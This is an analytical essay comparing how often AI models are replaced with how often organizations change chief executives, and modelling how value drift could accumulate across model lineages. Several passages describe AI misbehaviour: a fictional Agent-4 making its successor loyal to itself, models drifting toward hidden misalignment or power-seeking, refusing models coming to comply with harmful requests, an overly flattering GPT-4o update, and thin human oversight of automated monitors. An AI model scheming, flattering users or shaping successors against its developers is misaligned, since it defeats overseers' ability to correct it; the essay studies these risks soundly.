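# How often AI systems hand over to successors, compared with changes of leadership in organizations

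## The comparison and the argument built on it

Companies have to manage succession when a chief executive leaves, as do AI developers when they replace a model with a newer one. A *handoff* occurs when one leader or AI model passes its role, or the shaping of its successor, to the next. *Tenure* is how long a leader holds office or a model stays in a role, and the *handoff interval* is the calendar time between consecutive handoffs. That interval averages about eight years at large organizations, while leading AI developers in 2026 replaced their main models about every two months.

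Succession carries a risk of *drift*, a departure from the values or behaviour that someone meant to pass on. For example, a founder's insistence on product safety may fade under the second or third successor, and a model that refused certain requests may be replaced by one that grants them. Drift can be intended or unintended, and welcome or harmful.

### Two kinds of succession

A company's board formally chooses the next chief executive, but the incumbent often has a large say. Incumbents mentor candidates, and in a relay succession an heir apparent works beside the incumbent for some time before taking over. *CEO succession as a strategic option*, a research summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes this influence as significant. It also offers an explanation for why boards are slow to choose, which is that a bad appointment is expensive to undo, so a board can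 gain by watching the candidates for longer. The successor is a different person with their own history, and what they take from the incumbent comes through instruction, example, documents and the colleagues who stay on.

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. A *base model* is a trained model from which further training starts. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse requests for help with weapons. *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs, or its own outputs under different conditions. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026)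 studies a version in which the teacher and student are the same model. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to give the teacher's answers without it. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Some models that initially refused harmful requests came to comply with them over successive rounds, although the cues were harmless.

Older models now help make newer ones. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude also produces training data. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company explained that Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material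 can be used to train future versions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) adds another task that older models do, which is evaluating checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during training.

A *lineage* is a sequence of AI models in which each helps to produce, train or evaluate the next. In a *restarting chain*, developers train every generation from the same base model, so only data passes from one generation to the next. In a *continuing chain*, each generation starts from the previous one's weights, so a change in the weights persists until later training happens to remove it. A succession of chief executives is closer to a restarting chain, because a new executive doesn't inherit the predecessor's brain, but each executive also starts from a different "base model".

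People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, so none of this means that a model picks its successor as an incumbent leader might. It is an open research question whether a model would use such influence if it had it. The experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* put models in charge of a successor's configuration to see whether they train it as a continuation of themselves, subordinate it to themselves or leave it to the operator. The experiments were motivated by an earlier result in the same paper, that models that acknowledge other selves tend to favour replicating themselves.

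The most extreme form of this development is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, the loop can run through AI agents, humans and automated evaluators together, with no single program rewriting itself. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 that soon had to ask whether the term still applies when humans do some of the steps. He thinks that this partial version, with AI greatly speeding up the rest, already exists. An argument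 about drift doesn't have to settle the definition, because a model that writes a large share of the training data can pass on its habits even if a person signs off on every training run.

### The argument in premises

The comparison between the two kinds of succession supports the following argument.

1. Each handoff can introduce drift.
2. Handoffs between AI models come far more often per calendar year than handoffs between leaders.
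3. Outside correction runs largely on calendar time.
4. So more drift can build up in a lineage of AI models than in a line of chief executives before anyone corrects it.

An *outside observer* here is anyone who checks a leader or model without taking part in the handoff, such as a regulator, independent evaluator, researcher or board, though a board that appointed the leader may not qualify. The *correction lag* is the time from the start of drift to an effective correction, including noticing the drift, deciding what to do and acting.

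A handoff can introduce drift. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four model families by their attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The rate changed in every family between the two rounds of testing, rising by 8% for OpenAI's GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and falling by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. But the comparison covers only one handoff per family, and the argument depends on drift accumulating over successive handoffs.

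*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes mechanisms by which they could, including error accumulation, in which later updates build on earlier mistakes, and evaluator drift, a change in the criteria for judging updates. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs that it selected earlier, its blind spots may grow from round to round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the related point that developers must recheck any guarantees about the mechanism that selects successors once that mechanism has changed.

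A stronger claim is that the steps add up in a bad direction. The essay *Value drift threat models* describes a long line of successors, each with somewhat different motivations. Only motivations that survive every transition would remain. Power-seeking and tool-building would survive because the environment rewards them. Care for humans probably would not, because each successor would have a different concept of it and nothing outside a sufficiently powerful system could correct the change. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, raise a difficulty for such arguments. Developers notice and remove open misalignment, so a lineage would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is a rather specific condition. There would have to be some reason for drift to go from alignment to hidden misalignment rather than the reverse. One possible reason they consider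 is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but they know of no test of that claim. The argument in premises does not need the claim, because its first premise is only that drift can occur.

The premise about frequency can mostly be checked by counting. But a release is a weaker kind of handoff than a change of chief executive if the same people train both models, with the same charter and much the same data. The staff then provide the continuity, as a company's board and middle managers may when its chief executive changes. The less the old model shapes the new one, the less we can infer about drift from release dates.

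Many of the institutions that correction depends on cannot speed up at will. The Anthropic essay points out that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Inside Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, while 1,000 full-time human readers could read about a hundred million words. He also expects that the time to study a system and apply the lessons to its successor could become very short. Keeping a person in the loop may not help much if that person defers to the machine. Conitzer compares such a person to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk".

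The word "largely" in the third premise matters, though, because some correction runs at machine speed. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. Such checks keep pace with any release schedule. But they are prone to correlated error, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), because an AI verifier that learned from the same data as the system it checks is likely to accept the same plausible falsehoods.

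Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption about how much drift each handoff introduces. Eight years contain 48 two-month intervals. If the average handoff between AI models introduced one forty-eighth as much drift as the average change of chief executive, the two lines of succession would drift equally over eight years.

### The number of handoffs and the time to correct

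The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The *count claim* is that more handoffs produce more drift. The *lag claim* is that outsiders need a certain amount of calendar time to correct drift, whatever its origin, and that frequent handoffs mean more successors within that time.

Suppose that every handoff adds a little drift, and that before each release the developer runs reliable tests against a *fixed reference*: an unchanging standard, such as a written charter or the original model, against which developers train or measure every generation. Drift then appears six times a year and the developer removes it six times a year. The count claim is true, the lag claim is false and nothing builds up. (A charter serves as a fixed reference only while nobody rewrites it. Claude's constitution of January 2026 was itself a new text.)

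Suppose that handoffs copy values perfectly, but that in January one faulty batch of data gives a model a bad habit. If outsiders take a year to find the habit and get it corrected, five or six later models will have inherited it by then, and some of them will have produced training data for the others. A chief executive who acquired a bad habit in the same month would most likely still be in office the next January, with no successor to pass it to. In this case the lag claim is true and the count claim is false, because the frequent handoffs spread the original drift widely without creating any more.

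The two claims also imply different remedies. More faithful copying addresses the count claim but does not help an observer who is a year behind.

### Three possible clocks for drift

Whether the count claim holds depends on whether drift accumulates with each handoff, with each unit of change in the system, or with each year.

If every handoff introduces some error, as every act of copying does, the frequency of handoffs determines how fast the errors build up. Clark (2026) gives the standard illustration in *Automating AI Research*. An alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate becomes 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500. Fifty generations take a little over eight years with a handoff every two months, and four centuries with one every eight years. This calculation holds provided that the errors multiply as Clark assumes and nobody corrects them along the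 way.

If drift instead comes per unit of change, it depends on how much training, new data or new memory a system absorbs. Splitting a given amount of change into 48 small releases would then produce no more drift than making it in one large release. Clymer and colleagues come close to this view in their Alignment Drift Hypothesis: an AI system that is aligned at first will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. They count modifications regardless of size, but a modification need not be a handoff. In their main scenario, a single system with long-term memory changes its values as the memory grows, without any successor. A long-serving chief executive can change similarly while in office. AI lineages might still drift faster than companies by this measure, since models change a great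 deal in a year, but the pace of replacement would not be the cause. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either inaccurate or unproblematic.

A per-year clock measures drift by elapsed time and leaves handoffs out of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses a model of this kind. Its equation sets the rate at which alignment changes over time equal to a term for the forces that maintain alignment minus a term for structural drift, and it does not include the number of successors. Such drift could occur when users, laws or competitors change and a leader or model does not. Frequent replacement might then reduce drift, because the developer can train each new model against the current standard. However, the paper also compares the dilution of alignment to a photocopy of a photocopy, which fits a per-handoff clock.

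Probably no single measure of time is right, because copying errors plausibly increase with the number of handoffs, side effects of training with the amount of training, and obsolescence with calendar time. An experimenter could separate the effects of handoffs from those of training by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying the number of handoffs it is divided across. Release dates alone cannot separate them, because a developer that releases more often usually also changes more in a year.

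### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's essay describes three possible futures, one of which includes compounding drift. In the first, progress stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while humans still set research directions and judge the results. The company thinks this is probably where things are heading. In the third, AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement and build their successors themselves.

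The essay limits its warning to this last future, in which the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control of them. "More frequent" is a version of the count claim measured per handoff, and "less understood" is close to the lag claim. The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is. Clark's calculation with the 99.9% technique isn't independent support, because Clark is one of the essay's two authors.

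The same passage describes the opposite outcome. Models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions to the alignment problem that people have not found, or wise enough to halt development if they could not. This would require the early models in the chain to meet a high standard already. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that AIs should take over such work only if they are not scheming against their developers and are aligned and effective enough to align the next generation. If the early models met that standard, frequent handoffs would spread improvements as quickly as they would otherwise spread faults, so the handoff rate alone favours neither outcome. Anthropic concedes that it may be impossible to build tools that show which trend is under way.

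## How long leaders stay and how quickly AI models are replaced

Most figures for how long chief executives stay in office come from executive-search firms, which track different sets of companies and get different averages. In the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, chief executives who left in 2025 had served 8.5 years on average, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* puts the 2025 average at 7.1 years across leading stock indices worldwide, excluding interim chief executives. The lowest figure, 5.9 years, comes from Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies*, which covers more than 3,600 companies in 25 developed and 24 emerging markets.

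Chief executives who left S&P 1500 companies in 2025 had served an average of 8.5 years, but their tenures varied widely. Of these leaders, 37% left within five years and another 37% by their tenth year. If those two groups averaged 3 and 7.5 years, the remaining quarter must have averaged nearly 18. Korn Ferry found that 35% of departing leaders had served less than three years. Tenure also varies with ownership. Russell Reynolds Associates reports an average of 6.4 years for Britain's FTSE 100, where shareholders are widely dispersed, and 10.3 for the Euronext index, where families and states hold more of the shares.

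The averages also vary from year to year. Spencer Stuart's figure rose from 8.1 years in 2019 to a peak of 10.3 in 2021. *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by O'Kelley and Combe for Russell Reynolds Associates, reports that chief executives who left in the first half of 2026 had served an average of 9.0 years, up from 6.6 in the first half of 2025. Only 101 left in the 2026 period, so a few very long tenures could account for much of the rise.

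### Completed tenure, current tenure and turnover

All of these are completed tenures, which a firm can measure only after a leader leaves. A survey of sitting leaders measures how long each has served so far. If every leader served exactly eight years and companies changed leaders at a steady rate, sitting leaders would have served four years on average. The gap narrows when tenures vary, because a survey is more likely to include long-serving leaders. Suppose half of all leaders serve two years and half serve 14. Completed tenure still averages eight years, but the leaders who serve 14 years hold seven-eighths of the posts on any given day, and the average sitting leader has served 6.25 years.

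The American Council on Education's 2023 study of American college presidents found that those in office in 2022 had served 5.9 years on average, down from 8.5 in 2006. The 2022 average matches Korn Ferry's figure for chief executives, but the presidents were still in office, so their completed tenures may well average more.

Counting leadership changes gives a third measure, which is closer to the handoff interval. In a stable set of companies, the average interval is the number of companies divided by the number of changes per year. The S&P 1500 had 168 new chief executives in 2025, which implies a change every 8.9 years at each company, close to the average tenure Spencer Stuart reported. Korn Ferry counted 411 changes in its sample of 3,600 companies, which implies an interval of about 8.8 years, far longer than the 5.9 years departing leaders had served. Long-serving founders could explain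 the gap, since they lower the turnover rate and aren't yet counted among departing leaders.

Large companies change their chief executive roughly every decade, or slightly more often, particularly in 2025, when S&P 1500 companies appointed more new chief executives than in any year since 2010. But individual chief executives typically don't stay that long. About three-quarters of those who left S&P 1500 companies in 2025 did so by their tenth year.

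### Release dates and time in service

The table follows Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's main GPT models. These series were chosen partly for convenience. Anthropic also sells smaller models and a more expensive line called Fable, and counting every release would shorten the intervals between releases.

| Model | Release | Days since the model in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
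| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 169, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in between |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
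| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about four months, with other GPT-5 versions in between |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | about two months |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic made five replacements in 302 days, or about one every 60 days. The two replacements before that took an average of 93 days each.

A company normally has one chief executive at a time, so a chief executive's tenure is nearly the same as the time until the next one starts. A developer can keep several models in service at once, so a model can remain available after its successor is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and its successor 77 days later, but was not due to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT until October, about six months after its release.

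Customers don't all switch when a new model comes out. Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate by the payments company Ramp, based on billing data from 70,000 businesses, of how companies divided their spending among ten Anthropic models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%, while Opus 5, on sale for only the last week of the month, accounted for 3.5%. Opus 4.6 still had 6.9%, four times the share of its replacement, Opus 4.7, so many customers had apparently skipped a generation. Opus 4.5, by then eight months old, still had 0.7%.

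The ratio between human and AI turnover therefore depends on which human figure meets which AI figure.

| Average tenure of departing chief executives | Against 60 days (Opus 5 to Opus 5.5) | Against 77 days (GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol) | Against six months (GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 years (Korn Ferry, 2025) | 36 | 28 | 12 |
| 7.1 years (Russell Reynolds Associates, 2025) | 43 | 34 | 14 |
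| 8.5 years (Spencer Stuart, 2025) | 52 | 40 | 17 |
| 9.0 years (O'Kelley and Combe, first half of 2026) | 55 | 43 | 18 |

Using the longer figures for human tenure, leaders stay roughly 18 times as long as an AI model stays in service, and 50 times or a little more as long as the interval between model releases. The choice between these two AI measures changes the ratio by a factor of about three, more than the choice among the search firms' tenure figures does. The release interval is the better measure for the claim that more handoffs produce more drift, because that claim depends on the number of handoffs. Service life matters more for how long a faulty model stays in use.

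Companies also take longer over the handoff. Korn Ferry put the average transition in 2025 at about 78 days, from the incumbent's announcement to the new leader's start. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 in less time than that. When a board named the successor before the incumbent left, the successor had 75 days to prepare; otherwise, the successor had six. Spencer Stuart found that 17% of S&P 1500 boards appointing a new chief executive in 2025 kept the outgoing one on as executive chair, down from 30% two years earlier.

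### Which of these events are handoffs

A new AI model takes over answering customers when it is publicly released, but it can begin to take over shaping the next model earlier, when the developer's own staff start using it for research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay lists Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that spring, twice in its chart of code output, once for internal access and once for release.

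Some models are used in research without being released. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October, roughly one or two months apart. A tenure of 8.5 years would be about 100 times as long as a one-month interval. But the codenames don't establish that each model replaced the one before or helped to make the next. Anthropic could have been developing models of different sizes side by side.

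Releases also differ in how the developer made the new model. The developer can build on the existing model through post-training, the fine-tuning that follows the training of a base model, or train a new base model, which costs far more. The new model is a continuation of the old one only in the first case, and readers can't tell from a version number which method the developer used.

A model's behaviour can also change without a new version number. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. A list of releases would miss that change. It would also count a new base model and a light revision as one handoff each, which is a serious weakness if drift depends on the amount of training.

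How often handoffs happen is also separate from how much the old model contributes to each one. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of that contribution, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where humans have no part in it. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

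Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

That is a steep rise in six months, but the index is a prototype and Anthropic is measuring itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the lack of a standard method for such measurements and the risks of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index is also a limited guide to drift, because it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much Claude influences a successor's values. Claude could lead a lot of debugging without affecting the next model's character, or lead a small project on training data and affect it considerably.

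Human supervision at AL4 can also be limited. In August, about 30,000 agents (instances of Claude carrying out tasks) were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it goes ahead, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human, so human supervisors there mostly see what other software has selected. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

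Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its foundation in 2021, so every Claude model has been released under the same chief executive. His tenure is still shorter than the average for a departing S&P 1500 chief executive. The same leadership has approved each successor, which probably limits drift, and the record so far includes no case in which both the model and the chief executive changed. Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023. The comparison with companies is also less exact than the ratios suggest, because these models serve under a chief executive, and their turnover may be more like that of senior staff.

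### Whether turnover will speed up

In some forecasts, models replace one another much faster. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional developer whose Agent-2 is at work in January 2027. Agent-3 follows in March and Agent-4 in September. In the ending where the race between developers continues, Agent-5 arrives before the end of the year. These named agents arrive no faster than real models are released now, but the developer also updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. If each update counts as a handoff, about 3,100 would occur during a tenure of 8.5 years. Later in the scenario, Agent-4 sets out to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

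The research organization Forethought has studied the theory behind such scenarios. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all the research on AI software. Better software then supplies more research effort, but ideas also get harder to find. Progress accelerates, even with a fixed stock of chips, if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software performance, and slows if performance less than doubles.

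Handoffs could multiply without any new base models. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, the text of a talk, highlights "post training enhancements", which get more out of existing systems. These depend mainly on researchers having new ideas, so many automated researchers could speed them up even if the computing power for experiments did not grow much. A developer with that many researchers might revise the same base model repeatedly.

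METR has produced the most direct evidence on whether anything like this has begun. It estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate based on Anthropic's own benchmark index is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

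In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

That extrapolation needs more than a doubling of research speed. If AI makes research twice as fast and the multiple stays at two, progress is faster but steady. For the loop to sustain itself, the multiple would have to keep rising as the models improve, without matching growth in staff or chips. One year of data from one company is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases, and several findings weigh against a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their progress comes mainly from work done with AI assistance rather than from fully autonomous AI contributions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the conclusion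 in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. METR also thinks that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR took this figure from informal polls and treats it as very weak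 evidence.

The loop could plausibly stall at judging what to try next. Anthropic tested this by showing models part of a real research session and asking them for the next step. Another Claude, with access to each session's outcome, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. When the researcher had taken a detour, Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. When the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

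METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it says it has no confidence in that conclusion. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Public data also seems to offer little reassurance. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

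Faster progress does not necessarily bring more handoffs. Anthropic released Opus models about one and a half times as often after November 2025 as in the six months before, while METR's central estimate is that capabilities are growing about 1.9 times as fast as before. If these figures are right, each handoff now brings somewhat more change than it used to. But there have been few releases, and the confidence interval for METR's estimate starts at 1.5, so the change per handoff may not have grown at all.

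## How drift adds up over many handoffs

Over ten years, an AI lineage that replaces its model every 60 days goes through about 61 handoffs. A company whose chief executives serve 8.5 years each goes through about 1.2 on average. The lineage has 52 times as many handoffs, but whether it drifts 52 times as far depends on how the errors from successive handoffs combine. Simple mathematical models reduce drift to one number, such as the gap between the share of harmful requests an AI refuses and the share its developer intended.

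### Losing the same share each time

In the simplest model, each handoff preserves the same share, f, of what is left of the original trait, and nothing restores what is lost. After n handoffs, fⁿ of the trait remains. Clark applies this formula to an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate.

If each handoff loses 1% of the trait, f is 0.99. After ten years, the company retains 98.8% of the trait and the AI lineage retains 54%. Halving the trait takes 69 handoffs, which is a little over 11 years for the lineage and almost six centuries for the company. To retain 98.8% after ten years, the lineage could lose only about 0.019% per handoff.

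In practice, the losses are unlikely to be equal. Because the retained shares multiply, one bad handoff can do as much damage as dozens of mediocre ones. If sixty handoffs lose 0.1% each and one loses 40%, about 57% remains, close to the 54% that remains after 61 losses of 1%. Experiments on chains of language models can measure the average retention per generation, but that average may poorly predict the loss from the worst handoff. The formula also overstates the loss of traits that someone has written down, since a developer or board can go back to the text and restore them.

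### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Suppose that each handoff shifts the refusal rate by a random amount, that the successor is as likely to become stricter as more lenient, and that the shifts are independent. The refusal rate then follows a random walk, in which the shifts partly cancel. Because the variances of independent shifts add, if a single shift has a standard deviation of σ, the typical drift after n handoffs is σ√n. Over ten years, the AI lineage would typically drift seven times as far as the company.

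If every handoff instead introduces an error of size b in the same direction, the errors don't cancel. The drift after n handoffs is nb, so the lineage drifts the full 52 times as far.

Real handoffs probably combine a small consistent bias, b, with larger random errors of typical size σ. Random errors account for most of the drift at first, but the bias catches up after (σ/b)² handoffs. If the bias is a fifth of the typical random error, that takes 25 handoffs, or about four years for the AI lineage and more than two centuries for the company. A bias too small to matter in any realistic line of chief executives could therefore determine where an AI lineage ends up.

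Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, apply the random walk to AI training. Model collapse happens when generative models train repeatedly on their own outputs and gradually get worse. In the paper's basic example, the first model estimates the average of a bell curve from N real data points. It then generates N new points, the second model estimates the average from those, and so on. Each generation adds 1/N to the variance of the error, so the error grows without limit.

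The developer can prevent this by using more data in each generation. If the number of points doubles every generation, the total variance never exceeds 2/N. Xu and colleagues show that the amount of data has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased. So even in a chain that nobody corrects, the number of handoffs doesn't determine the drift, because the developer can take more care at each successive handoff.

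In a second example, each model estimates the spread of the curve instead of its average. The estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero. But the errors multiply from one handoff to the next, and with a fixed number of data points, the spread shrinks to almost zero in nearly every chain that runs long enough. The average spread across all chains stays the same because a few rare chains end up with an enormous spread. A lineage could lose variety in its outputs this way even if no single handoff is consistently biased.

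The tests a developer uses to choose between candidate models can also introduce consistent bias. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that a biased evaluator can distort selection even if it never changes. A test that gives slightly too much credit for finished tasks, and too little for staying within authorization, would favour the wrong candidate a little more often than the right one at every handoff. A fixed reference therefore protects against drift only if it measures the intended values accurately.

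### A pull toward the target, or away from it

A more general model lets existing drift affect what happens next:

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + e

Here xₙ is the drift after n handoffs, e is the new error, and a is the share of the existing drift that carries over. When a is 1, the errors add up, as in the previous models. When a is 0.9, each handoff removes a tenth of the existing drift, perhaps because the developer compares the new model with a charter and trains away part of the difference.

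Drift then stays bounded. If each handoff adds the same error b, the drift levels off at b/(1 − a), or 10b for a = 0.9, where each handoff removes as much drift as it adds. If the errors are random, the drift settles at a typical size of σ/√(1 − a²), or about 2.3σ for the same a.

When a is greater than 1, each handoff amplifies the existing drift, and the total grows without limit. This could happen if a model that has become too lenient writes training data that makes its successor even more lenient. A negative a describes overcorrection, in which a developer who finds a model too lenient makes the next one too strict. The swings shrink if a is between −1 and 0 and grow if a is below −1.

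The table gives the drift after ten years under different values of a.

| Assumption | Company, 1.2 handoffs | AI lineage, 61 handoffs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, a = 1 | 1.1σ | 7.8σ | 7.2 |
| Errors in one direction, a = 1 | 1.2b | 61b | 52 |
| Errors in one direction, a = 0.9 | 1.2b | 10b | 8.6 |
| Errors in one direction, a = 0.5 | 1.1b | 2b | 1.8 |
| Errors in one direction, a = 1.05 | 1.2b | 370b | 310 |

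Small differences in a greatly change the total drift over 61 handoffs but barely change it over one or two. If each handoff removes half of the existing drift, the AI lineage drifts less than twice as far as the company, even with 52 times as many handoffs. If each handoff amplifies existing drift by 5%, the lineage drifts about 310 times as far as the company. A company can manage without knowing whether a is above or below 1 because it changes chief executives so few times in a decade.

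The bounded cases assume that the correction is ready at every handoff. If preparing it takes longer than the time between handoffs, the correction applies to a model that the developer has already replaced, and the equation no longer holds.

One possible source of the pull is data the models did not produce. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, some of which people have selected. It defines a number κ, which plays the same role as *a*. If κ is below 1, the distance from a stable point shrinks at least as fast as κᵗ after t rounds. A large enough share of real data in every round guarantees that such a point exists and that the models converge to it. The proof assumes that the loss functions have a single lowest point, which is generally not true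 for large neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments support the findings without that assumption.

Models that converge to a stable point have stopped changing, but they may not have the intended values. More human selection moves an isolated model closer to what people prefer. But Zhang and colleagues found that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection for one of them can leave that model less aligned in the long run.

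### Many small handoffs or a few large ones

All the ratios so far assume that every handoff introduces the same amount of error, but a new model may be only a light revision of the old one. A fairer test fixes the total change at C and divides it into m equal steps.

If every handoff adds an error of the same size, the total error after m handoffs grows in proportion to m when the errors share a direction and to √m when they are independent. Retraining a model's character after each new pretraining run might add this kind of fixed error, because the developer has to repeat it whether the new base model is slightly better or much better.

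If the variance of the error in each step is proportional to the size of the step, the number of steps does not affect the total variance. When a total change of size C is split into m equal steps, each step has a variance of kC/m, for some constant k, and the variances add up to kC. Errors would behave this way if they came from many small, independent accidents during training, because dividing the training differently would not change the number of accidents.

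If the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the step, splitting the change into smaller steps reduces the total error. Each step has a typical error of sC/m, where s is another constant, and m independent steps together have a typical error of sC/√m. Fifty-two small steps would produce about a seventh of the error of one large step. This proportionality might hold where the main difficulty is predicting how a large change will turn out, and a developer who takes small steps can measure each result before choosing the next step. The benefit disappears if every step errs in the same direction by the same percentage of its size, since the total error is then the same for any m.

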